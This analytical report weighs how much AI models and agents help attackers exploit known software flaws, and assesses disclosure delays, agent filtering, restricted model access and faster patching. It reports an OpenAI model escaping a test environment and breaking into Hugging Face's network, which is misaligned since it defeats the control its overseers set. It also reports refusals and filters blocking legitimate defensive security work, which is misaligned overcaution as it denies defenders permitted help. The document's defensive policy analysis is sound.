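Experiments that give a model more or fewer documents, such as the CVE-GENIE tests, help estimate what retrieval contributes. They cannot measure uplift because they have no group of people working without AI. A biology study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) comes closer to measuring uplift by comparing novices who had only the internet, novices who also had language models, and the models by themselves.

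A fairly small trial can detect a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 45% at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 22 people in each group. For a rise from 10% to 20%, it needs about 200 in each group.

### RAND's randomised trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the main trial on this question from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI tools, and the rest were in control groups without them. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

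The trial's participants ranged from novices to technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity. They worked on three attack chains, each a series of steps towards a complete attack. The tasks covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so the trial tested more than known flaws with published exploits.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Across skill levels, the differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, meaning they could plausibly have arisen by chance.

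Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either. The comparisons also include only people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

Aguirre and colleagues give no confidence intervals in their summary, but the size of the trial allows a rough estimate. With about 78 people in each half, a 95% interval for a difference in completion rates could extend up to 16 percentage points on either side of the result. The interval for novices alone would be wider. If they made up half the sample, AI's true effect on their completion rate for the easiest chain could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 40 points.

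The trial therefore does not show that AI was useless to novices. The result for the harder chains is more informative, because even a trial of this size would probably have detected an effect as large as 35 points. The chatbots of 2025 did not help many people complete a difficult attack.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Someone working from a public advisory might get similar help understanding the flaw and setting up the tools, then get stuck when the exploit failed.

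Refusals also held people back. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The results therefore apply to commercial models with their safeguards on. An attacker using an equally capable open-weight model that rarely refuses might have gained more.

### What the control group could use

In their summary, Aguirre and colleagues say only that the control groups had no access to AI, not whether they could search the web. If both the control groups and the AI groups could search, the differences between them are direct estimates of uplift as defined above. If the control groups could not, the AI may have helped partly by replacing a search engine, and the uplift for someone with the internet would probably be smaller.

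Uplift studies vary a great deal in what they give the control group. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a RAND-led team interviewed 16 researchers who had run such studies or were running them. Some studies limit the control group to basic web search or other non-AI tools, while others provide human experts or different software. One researcher gave the example of Copilot, an AI programming assistant. Programmers had automatic code completion before Copilot, so comparing it with no assistance at all would exaggerate its benefit.

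Keeping a control group away from AI is also hard. Another researcher contrasted this with a drug trial, where people who are not given the drug probably cannot get it elsewhere. Anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot, and an ordinary search engine may display an AI-written answer. If control participants use AI, uplift will usually look smaller than it is. The researchers suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking sites, and offering an amnesty afterwards to those who admit breaking the rules.

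The AI can change during a trial too. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests and that the team could no longer access the earlier version. RAND's trial ran for about five months, long enough for a model to change in this way.

The right comparison also changes over time. In 2022, people mostly had a search engine and some security tools. By 2026, they also had free chatbots and downloadable models. A company that wants to know how much danger a new model would add should compare it with those chatbots and models. Researchers who want to know how much AI has changed hacking altogether should still compare it with search alone, because yearly comparisons with the previous year's models could each show a small gain even as the total became very large.

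### RAND's test of a coding agent

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that these models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process stopped responding. Participants in the trial had up to eight hours, and even technical users with chatbots almost never finished the harder challenges.

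RAND's own staff ran this re-test, with no new participants, random assignment or control group. It is strong evidence that the agent could do these tasks, but weaker evidence of what a novice would achieve with it. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve the challenges, which is plausible given how little guidance the agent needed. But the researchers already knew the challenges, and may have been better than a beginner at noticing when a process had stalled.

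If novices could match the re-test results, their uplift on the harder challenges would be close to 100 points, since almost nobody in the control groups finished them. This is an upper limit and assumes that a control group with web access would have done equally badly, but it is far larger than chance could explain.

The agent's results may not all be independent. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the target. This saved it time and money, so its own time and cost understate the work involved. They also warn that an agent could build on an earlier break-in that the victim had not fully cleaned up.

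Sperisen and colleagues do not say in their summary whether Claude Code could search the web. RAND published its account of the trial at the end of May, and the re-test used models from before then, so the agent probably could not have looked up RAND's description of the challenges. If it had web access, it could still have looked up documentation or published exploits for the software involved. The re-test had only one condition, so it cannot show what web search contributed.

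The re-test changed both the model and how it was used. The trial's participants had 2025 chatbots, which suggest steps for a person to carry out, whereas Claude Code carries out the steps itself. Testing the same 2026 model as a chatbot and as an agent would have separated the two effects.

### When the person is the bottleneck

A hacking contest offers some evidence on why the agent did so much better than people with chatbots. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of the 95 entrants in a 24-hour university contest. The organisers wrote 17 new challenges, so there were no published solutions to find. The participants had an AI assistant that recorded their conversations, and the researchers analysed 2,299 messages.

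The main obstacle was often how participants used the AI. They wrote vague prompts and left out information the model needed. Many had planned to work alongside the assistant but handed it whole tasks as time ran short. Skilled users gave it more technical detail and got better results, while beginners tended to repeat a request, hoping for a better answer. Some beginners did use it to learn concepts they didn't know, and solved challenges they otherwise could not have solved.

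Tang and colleagues also ran four agent designs on the same challenges, each with three Claude models. The best combination cost $96.32 to run and scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place. With a weak model, all four designs did about equally badly. With stronger models, the designs that could plan over many steps and use interactive tools did best. This suggests that the newer models and the switch to an agent both contributed to the success of RAND's re-test.

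Every participant had the assistant, so the study doesn't measure uplift. But it suggests that a trial of chatbots can underestimate a model that works well with little human direction. If an agent succeeds more often by itself than a novice does with a chatbot, the novice can let the agent do the work.

### Whether beginners or experts gain more

RAND's estimates suggest that AI narrows the gap between novices and technical users, though the difference may be due to chance. Results from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, suggest the opposite. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports results for 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams in the company's three-day, 36-challenge NeuroGrid contest in November 2025. Overall, the AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as the human-only teams. Among elite teams,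 they completed up to 4.1 times as many, while less-skilled teams had weaker results.

Hack The Box describes its comparison of teams with and without AI agents as the largest controlled one of its kind, but it didn't randomly assign teams to use AI. The teams that used agents may have differed from the others in skill, preparation or budget. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that in a 2026 contest run by the same company, AI agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams, mostly alongside people who were already among the strongest. A simple comparison of teams with and without agents would therefore attribute some of those people's skill to the AI.

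Both patterns could also be real. If most experts can do an easy task without help, AI can raise only the beginners' success rate. On a hard task, an expert may be able to correct the model's mistakes when a beginner cannot. An agent that needs no correction would help beginners most, because the expert's ability to correct it would no longer matter. RAND's re-test suggests that agents had reached that point on its challenges by April 2026.

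*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a newer test on a harder target, in which two OpenAI models autonomously compromised a simulated company network. The UK's AI Security Institute had hardened the network and planted no route for an attack. This test again measured what AI can do by itself. A novice with only a search engine would very probably have failed on such a network, so the uplift could be large for anyone with access to those models.

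### The case against calling it uplift

Sceptics argue that much AI-assisted hacking only combines existing pieces, such as a public advisory, an exploit that may also be public, and scanning tools that have been free for years. In their view, an agent saves its user some reading and typing, and only attacks that people could not already assemble from the same parts would be evidence of a new danger.

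Early evidence supported the sceptics. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, found that leading models usually complied with requests for help with cyberattacks but were only moderately accurate. They concluded that these assistants gave attackers a limited advantage and posed a moderate risk. They also argued that the risk depends on whether attackers adopt a model and what harm they can do with it, so testing the model's skill is not enough. RAND's results for people with chatbots fit their assessment fairly well, but its results for the coding agent do not.

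The sceptics are right that an attack can be dangerous without containing anything new. Anthropic gave its maximum risk score, 100, to an espionage campaign it disrupted in 2025, although the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk groups do. They differed in using an AI agent to link the stages of the attack. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told Breaking Defense (2025) that earlier stories about AI in cybersecurity had concerned only one or a few stages of an attack or defence, whereas Claude seemed to have automated most of the stages in this campaign.

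Combining public information counts as uplift only if the user could not have done it without the agent, and many people could not. Even the experienced researchers in the study by Dang and colleagues failed to reproduce most flaws from the published reports alone, and a beginner would probably have done worse. An agent that gets a broken public exploit to run gives that beginner a new ability, even if every line of the finished code already existed somewhere.

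Sperisen and colleagues make a similar argument about "script kiddies", attackers who rely on code written by others. These attackers used to need a more skilled programmer to prepare an exploit, even for a known vulnerability, but Claude Code can now write the script on request. This helps them least when a flaw already has a reliable Metasploit module, and more when it has only an advisory, a patch or a faulty proof of concept, as many flaws do.

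### Speed and scale

Uplift in a single attempt can be zero while the total harm rises. The expected number of break-ins is roughly:

number of attackers × targets tried by each × success rate per target

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 attackers each try 20 servers and break into 10% of them, for a total of 200 break-ins. If an agent gives each attacker time to try 200 servers at the same success rate, the total rises to 2,000. If it also lets 200 beginners do the same, the total rises to 6,000, even though the chance of breaking into any given server is still 10%.

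The measured uplift also depends on the test's time limit. If an expert needs 20 hours to adapt an exploit without AI and two hours with it, a 24-hour test will show no uplift, but an eight-hour test will show a very large one. For known vulnerabilities, shorter limits are often more realistic, because attackers are trying to get in before their targets install the patch.

Speed and scale are forms of uplift, but like success rates, they need to be compared with what attackers can do without AI. Only the speed and reach that AI adds beyond what ordinary attack scripts provide should count. The PaperCut attacker reached a first victim in under four hours, but nobody knows how long the same person would have taken with a search engine and conventional tools.

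There is some evidence that AI helps less skilled people attack at scale. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker reportedly used stolen passwords to get into devices that had no second login check. Because the attacker relied on passwords, the case is weaker evidence that AI helps people use published exploits.

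AI agents may also give experts more labour. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of skilled people has been a major limit on large cyber operations, and that AI agents will ease that shortage. A government with 50 capable hackers might learn no new technique from an agent but could run many more operations at once. Price also matters. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports growing concern among researchers about cheaper models.

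### Gains for defenders

Defenders can use the same tools, so the help these tools give attackers does not directly lead to more successful attacks. Sperisen and colleagues note that hacking challenges miss this effect because nobody is defending the target. They recommend tests in which people or systems try to detect and stop the attack.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* makes the optimistic case that AI favours attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. Its main example is an OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's network. Hugging Face detected the intrusion almost immediately, with help from its own AI agents. This shows that AI can help a well-equipped technology company notice an attack, though the attacker had already got in.

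The balance is probably less favourable to defenders when vulnerabilities are already known. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists lasting advantages on both sides. Defenders control their own networks and can monitor them, while attackers need only one success and can choose whom to strike and when. An attacker with a fresh exploit can target organisations that have not yet installed the patch. Those organisations can use AI to identify urgent updates, but somebody still has to install them, which may mean taking an important system offline.

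## Proposals to limit the harm, and what the evidence says of each

An organisation that takes a week to install a patch has a much better chance of avoiding an attack if attackers need longer than a week to build an exploit. Software makers, AI developers and researchers have proposed four ways to help defenders fix flaws before attackers exploit them: publish fewer details about flaws or publish them later, filter what agents read, reserve the most capable models for vetted defenders, and ship patches faster.

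How well each proposal would work depends on the attacker. Someone with a model like Mythos Preview or GLM 5.3 can sometimes build an exploit from the fix alone, but an attacker with a weaker model, or none, usually needs another person's write-up or code.

### Publishing less, or later

Most researchers who find a flaw report it privately and set a deadline for making it public, which has usually been 90 days. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, also delays releasing technical details so that users have time to install the fix.

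| Who sets the rule | Time before a flaw becomes public | Delay on technical details after a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | 30 days, if the vendor meets the deadline |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | 90 days | 45 days |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | 30 days |
| GNOME, a Linux desktop project, from August 2026 | 30 days | None |
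| Private mailing list for Linux distributors | 14 days | Not specified |
| Linux kernel, for flaws found with AI | None | None |

The Project Zero figures come from Willis (2025), and Anthropic's new figures come from its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. VulnCheck quotes Anthropic's older terms, and Openwall keeps the statistics for the distributors' list.

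Disclosure deadlines are shrinking partly because maintainers seldom use the full 90 days. GNOME (2026) found that its maintainers fix a flaw within about three weeks or not at all, so keeping it secret for the remaining two months protected nobody.

The other reason is that several people with similar AI tools may find the same flaw. The Linux kernel's new rules treat flaws found with AI as already public because several researchers tend to find them at the same time, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. GNOME considered this approach too extreme, and unkind to maintainers, who would feel pressured to fix the flaw immediately.

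If maintainers don't speed up, shortening disclosure deadlines to 30 days will put many more unpatched flaws on the public record for agents to find. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629 of them, or about 12%, though some of the reports were recent and some may have been false alarms. Anthropic does allow extensions, and it limits how many reports it sends to a project at once.

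Delaying technical details after a fix is easier to justify, at least against weaker attackers. CVE-GENIE reproduced fewer flaws when it had the patch but not the advisory or proof of concept, and Opus 4.8 could not turn a Windows patch into a working exploit. Mythos Preview sometimes could, so delaying the write-up by 30 days would have given defenders little extra time on the flaws it exploited.

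### Keeping the fix itself private

Since the fix is often the best clue to a flaw, Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship. They also advise against patching several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

A Linux case from May 2026 shows how a public fix can expose a flaw before its details are due to be released. Hyunwoo Kim had reported a flaw known as Dirty Frag, and the details were meant to stay secret until 12 May, according to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*. But a developer had already put a fix in the kernel's public networking code, and a well-known security researcher pointed out publicly that the flaw resembled another recent one. SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, describes reading the fix, working out the attack and publishing an exploit on 7 May, without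 having been in contact with the people keeping the flaw secret.

Kim published a full write-up and a working exploit the same day, before users had a complete set of patches. The Record reports that nobody knew which third party had broken the embargo, and SiCk claims only one of the exploits in circulation. SiCk doesn't mention using AI, so the case mainly shows that reporting a flaw privately offers little protection when the fix is public.

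When fixes are made privately, fewer people can review them, and companies that build on the software may not learn that a change matters. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, removes unneeded details from the descriptions of security fixes and releases them quickly. In the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, another participant, Yves-Alexis Perez, objected that people who package Linux for users then miss some of those fixes. Greg KH (2026), a senior kernel developer, replied that a new EU law will require projects to report their security fixes from late 2027, which should give packagers a list to follow.

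Some maintainers have considered going further and closing their source code. Eden (2026), in *Does Mythos mean you need to shut down your Open Source repositories?*, argues that this gives no meaningful protection, because archives and AI companies already have copies. Those copies won't contain future fixes, so closing the code would hide some clues from attackers. But an attacker can still compare the compiled program before and after an update, as Mythos Preview did with Windows. Private development keeps attackers from seeing a fix before its release, but it doesn't protect users who haven't yet installed the update.

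### The argument for open publication

Security researchers have argued for decades about full disclosure, the practice of publishing everything about a flaw, including attack code. The case for it is stronger than it may sound.

Making a flaw public can bring in more people to fix it. At GNOME, people who do not regularly work on the project sometimes repair a neglected flaw once it is public and has a CVE number, which they could not do while it was secret. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, writes that the security coordinators of OpenStack, a large project for running cloud services, have so many private reports that they are accidentally breaking their own embargoes, and that public reports would let them draw on many more volunteers. The Linux kernel project also holds that wider review produces better fixes, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New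 Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*.

Secrecy may also deny defenders information that attackers already have. Tarreau (2026) argues that embargoes "now play against security" because users stay exposed while anyone with enough determination can find the same flaw. In this view, even a small model can find the flaw if someone runs it enough times.

Keeping flaws secret has also become harder. Stanley reports that developers now use public AI services to write fixes for embargoed flaws, which puts the details on another company's computers, and that many resist being told not to use them.

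Defenders also use attack code. In March 2021, GitHub removed an exploit for ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft's mail server. *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, published by Tenable, argues that the removal stopped researchers from studying the attack and writing ways to detect it, while attackers carried on. The researcher who published the code said it would prompt organisations to patch, according to CyberScoop.

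Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins on the other side of that dispute. He noted that more than 50,000 servers were still unpatched and called the release of a complete attack reckless. In the mailing-list thread, Bachmeyer (2026) quotes an objector who similarly complains that public bug reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers.

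Stanley's colleagues also doubted that a flaw found with AI is effectively public. They argued that finding it can be slow and expensive, that some business contracts forbid AI companies to learn from customers' data, and that new data takes about six months to reach a model, which is longer than any of OpenStack's embargoes. The last two points address the fear that a model will learn about the flaw from one customer and reveal it to another, but not Tarreau's argument that somebody else will find the flaw independently.

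The evidence favours publishing advisories promptly and holding back finished attack code for a few weeks after the patch. Defenders need the advisory to know what to update, and the code helps weaker attackers most. But the delay also hinders defenders who want to use the code to test their systems in those same weeks. A project could help them by giving them detection rules first, though rules detailed enough to be useful may reveal much of the attack.

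### GitHub's rules

After the ProxyLogon dispute, GitHub proposed new rules and asked for comments. Most respondents were unhappy, according to SecurityWeek. One said that GitHub was appointing itself to judge what counts as harm, and that by some definitions all of Metasploit would count as harmful. Another, Robert Graham, pointed out that attackers had automated the download of Graham's code, so Graham would technically have broken the rules.

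GitHub now allows exploit code for research and assumes that people who post it mean well. If attackers are using GitHub itself to deliver code in a very widespread attack, GitHub may restrict that copy, usually by requiring visitors to log in. It removes code only as a last resort, tries to keep restrictions temporary and lets people appeal.

GitHub's rules on exploit code will rarely stop an agent. An attacker can give the agent an account, and GitHub does not try to remove every other copy of an exploit. With React2Shell, it would have had to deal with hundreds of exploits. The ProxyLogon code that GitHub removed came from fixes that a researcher had reverse-engineered within about a week, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021). Removing the code kept it from people who could not reverse-engineer the fixes themselves, but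 some models can now do this.

A stricter policy might still have slowed the attacker that Unit 42 described. The agent chose its exploits by sorting GitHub repositories by stars, and without those repositories it would have had to find another source or write its own. But its attacks failed anyway, so the case doesn't show how much harm removing the repositories would have prevented.

### Filtering what agents retrieve

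An AI developer could stop an agent from opening pages that contain attack code, or could intervene only when the agent starts to build or launch an attack.

Blocking sites works best when the developer knows which ones the agent needs. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes agents that look for flaws in Chrome's source code on machines without general internet access. Google intercepts every network request and allows each program to reach only the destinations listed for it. A general-purpose agent needs much more of the web. Blocking GitHub, the most obvious target, would also block the source code, patches and advisories that defenders rely on.

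A classifier could instead check each page. The filter that Nawal and colleagues tested missed most of the harmful pages. It did far better on finished answers, but its false-alarm rate was at least 21% when the model had read a page.

False alarms matter because attackers are probably a small minority of the people who ask about flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 10,000 security tasks are attacks, and that a filter catches 90% of them. If the filter also flagged 21% of legitimate tasks, it would stop 9 attacks and interrupt about 2,100 legitimate tasks. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would still interrupt about 100 legitimate tasks.

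Developers have published more about their use of such classifiers than about the classifiers' errors, so the burden on defenders is known mostly from anecdotes. AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Claude Code to explain part of a malicious software package that was stealing data from Claude Code's own users. A classifier blocked the request and directed the author to Anthropic's verification program. This is one person's account, reconstructed from memory, but reading malware is ordinary defensive work.

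Page filters do almost nothing to stop a model that can work out an exploit from the fix alone. A security patch looks like any other change to a program, especially when its developers have given it a dull description, and blocking patches would stop programmers from doing their jobs. Checks on the agent's later actions work better. They can look for a working exploit or an attempt to reach someone else's server, whether the agent learned of the flaw from a blog, a patch or its own tests.

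Both kinds of filter work only if the attacker uses a service that runs them, and someone with an open-weight model can avoid such services. Filtering is therefore most useful against people who use a mainstream product and give up, or lose time, when a filter blocks them.

### Restricting the strongest models

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, when it decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a model as strong. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

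In June, Anthropic added 150 organisations to its cybersecurity program, Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and health care, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The project's members have since moved into the most permissive tier of Anthropic's verification program.

Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that OpenAI similarly limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted members of its Trusted Access for Cyber program, the forerunner of the Daybreak tiers. The model refuses fewer requests and can look for flaws in compiled software.

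Closed models have only a short head start over open-weight ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. On 70 separate cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as one released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

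In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM 5.3's lag at six to seven months on Epoch's index of cybersecurity skill. The lag was shorter for building exploits, since GLM 5.3 came out about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Price is not much of a barrier either. AISI estimated that a full run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the comparable Claude models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far, cost $1.19.

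Six months would be valuable if defenders could repair most of the flaws in that time. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May, and checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. In November, 12% of the reported open-source flaws had a known patch, which suggests that these steps were still the bottleneck. That figure excludes flaws that companies repaired in their own products, and there could be many more of those.

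In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls the project a public-relations success and complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic released too few details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, keeping Mythos from attackers did little to hinder them. Anthropic's tests and ExploitBench suggest that Mythos is better at exploiting flaws that have already been found, but they don't settle whether it is better at finding them.

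Restricting access also favours some defenders over others. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power because they help decide who gets the best defensive tools. Glasswing's partners at first had to keep their findings inside the program, and Anthropic relaxed that rule only in May, according to Quartz (2026).

Small projects can fare worst. Claude refused to help Madhavapeddy look for a flaw in software that Madhavapeddy helps maintain, and a commenter on Schneier's blog noted that Madhavapeddy had appealed publicly for Glasswing access. As a condition of verification, Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data, and customers who normally forbid this have to set up a separate workspace.

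Members can also suddenly lose access to a model their defences depend on. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone.

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues for the opposite policy, on the grounds that open models and tools give defenders the same abilities as attackers instead of concentrating them in a few rich organisations. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in this policy, but the argument fits Madhavapeddy's experience. Its weakness is that attackers get the same models on the same day, can remove any safeguards, and can start using a new model faster than thousands of volunteer projects can.

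Limiting access to the newest closed models still protects the hardest targets for a while. GLM 5.3 failed to break into Chrome, and a stronger closed model might have succeeded. For an easier target with a public patch, such as PaperCut, the open-weight models are already good enough, so the limits change little.

### Patching faster

Of the four proposals, only faster patching doesn't depend on controlling what attackers know or which model they use. Once a user installs the fix, an exploit for that flaw fails no matter who wrote it.

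Browser makers have gone furthest in speeding up releases. Mozilla now releases Firefox's smaller updates weekly instead of roughly monthly. Chrome went from a new version every four weeks to one every two weeks on 8 September 2026, in part to shrink the patch gap (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Fresher features, faster fixes*). Google also ships weekly security updates for Chrome and has been testing two a week.

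A simple model gives a rough estimate of how release frequency affects users' exposure. Suppose that a fix becomes public at a random moment between two releases, that it ships in the next one, and that an attacker starts work immediately. If releases come every T days and the attacker needs x days, with x less than T, users are exposed for an average of (T − x)² ÷ 2T days before the release. If the attacker needs longer than T, the release always comes first.

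| Time between releases | Attacker needs 12 hours | Attacker needs 2 days | Attacker needs 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 13.5 days | 12.1 days | 5.8 days |
| 1 week | 3.0 days | 1.8 days | 0 |
| Half a week | 1.3 days | 0.3 days | 0 |

GLM 5.3's fastest success against Firefox took twelve hours, and Epoch limited each attempt to two days. Weekly releases stop an attacker who needs ten days and cut exposure to the fastest attacker by more than three quarters. Some exposure remains, which is why Ament and colleagues think a weekly schedule may be too slow. In practice, fixes may also miss the next release. The median wait for the Firefox flaws that Anthropic studied was 19 days.

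The table covers the time up to the release, not the time users take to install it. Google can find the right fix, test it and ship it in a day or two, but the update takes effect only when the user restarts Chrome, and people put that off. Google is developing a way to replace parts of the running browser without a restart. On Macs, Chrome already restarts itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open.

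Frequent updates create more chances for something to break, and a large organisation may want to test each one before installing it. According to SC Media, Google offers these customers a version of Chrome on an eight-week cycle, but recommends the two-week version as the most secure choice for most business users.

The number of security fixes is also growing. Chrome 149 and 150 together contained 1,072 fixes, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Google has AI agents to draft and test fixes, but most open-source projects have nothing comparable. The person who tracked security reports for GNOME, with support from the software company Red Hat, announced in July that the work had become tiring and that they would stop tracking new reports in November. They have no successor yet.

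Evidence from real attacks supports faster patching, but patching can't stop attacks that begin before a patch exists. The PaperCut campaign began four days after the patch was released, so a school that had installed the patch within three days would have been safe from that attacker. Other attackers had been using the flaws since before the release.

### Devices that cannot follow

Many machines cannot be updated every week. Xiao and colleagues name industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances. A factory may allow maintenance only at fixed times, a hospital may need a machine to keep running, and a device's owner may have to wait for an update that only the manufacturer can supply.

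The delay often begins before the device's maker has a fix to ship. Willis describes an "upstream patch gap", in which the supplier of a component such as a chip driver has a fix but the companies that use the component have not yet built it into their products. To shorten this gap, Project Zero began announcing flaws in July 2025 within about a week of reporting them, naming the supplier and product but giving no technical details. Companies that use the component then know to ask about a fix.

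Willis expected this notice to be of no real help to attackers. Madhavapeddy's experience a year later makes that less certain, because an agent found a flaw from only a rough idea of it. A product name is much vaguer, but if the product is a small component, an attacker could still use the name to decide where an agent should search for the next 90 days.

Defenders can protect machines that can't be patched yet by blocking the attack before it reaches the flaw. Madhavapeddy proposes this kind of "virtual patching" for open-source projects, with a network provider filtering out requests that match a known attack. Cloudflare's firewall stopped at least one of the PaperCut attacks in a similar way. Virtual patching helps only with attacks that arrive over a network the defender can filter, and an attacker can try to disguise the request.

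Xiao and colleagues prefer to reduce the number of flaws in software. Developers can rewrite important components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors, or add protections that make a whole class of exploits fail. Google is doing both in Chrome, though most of the browser is still written in C++, where memory errors are common. That work will take years, and a medical device already in use may never benefit from it.
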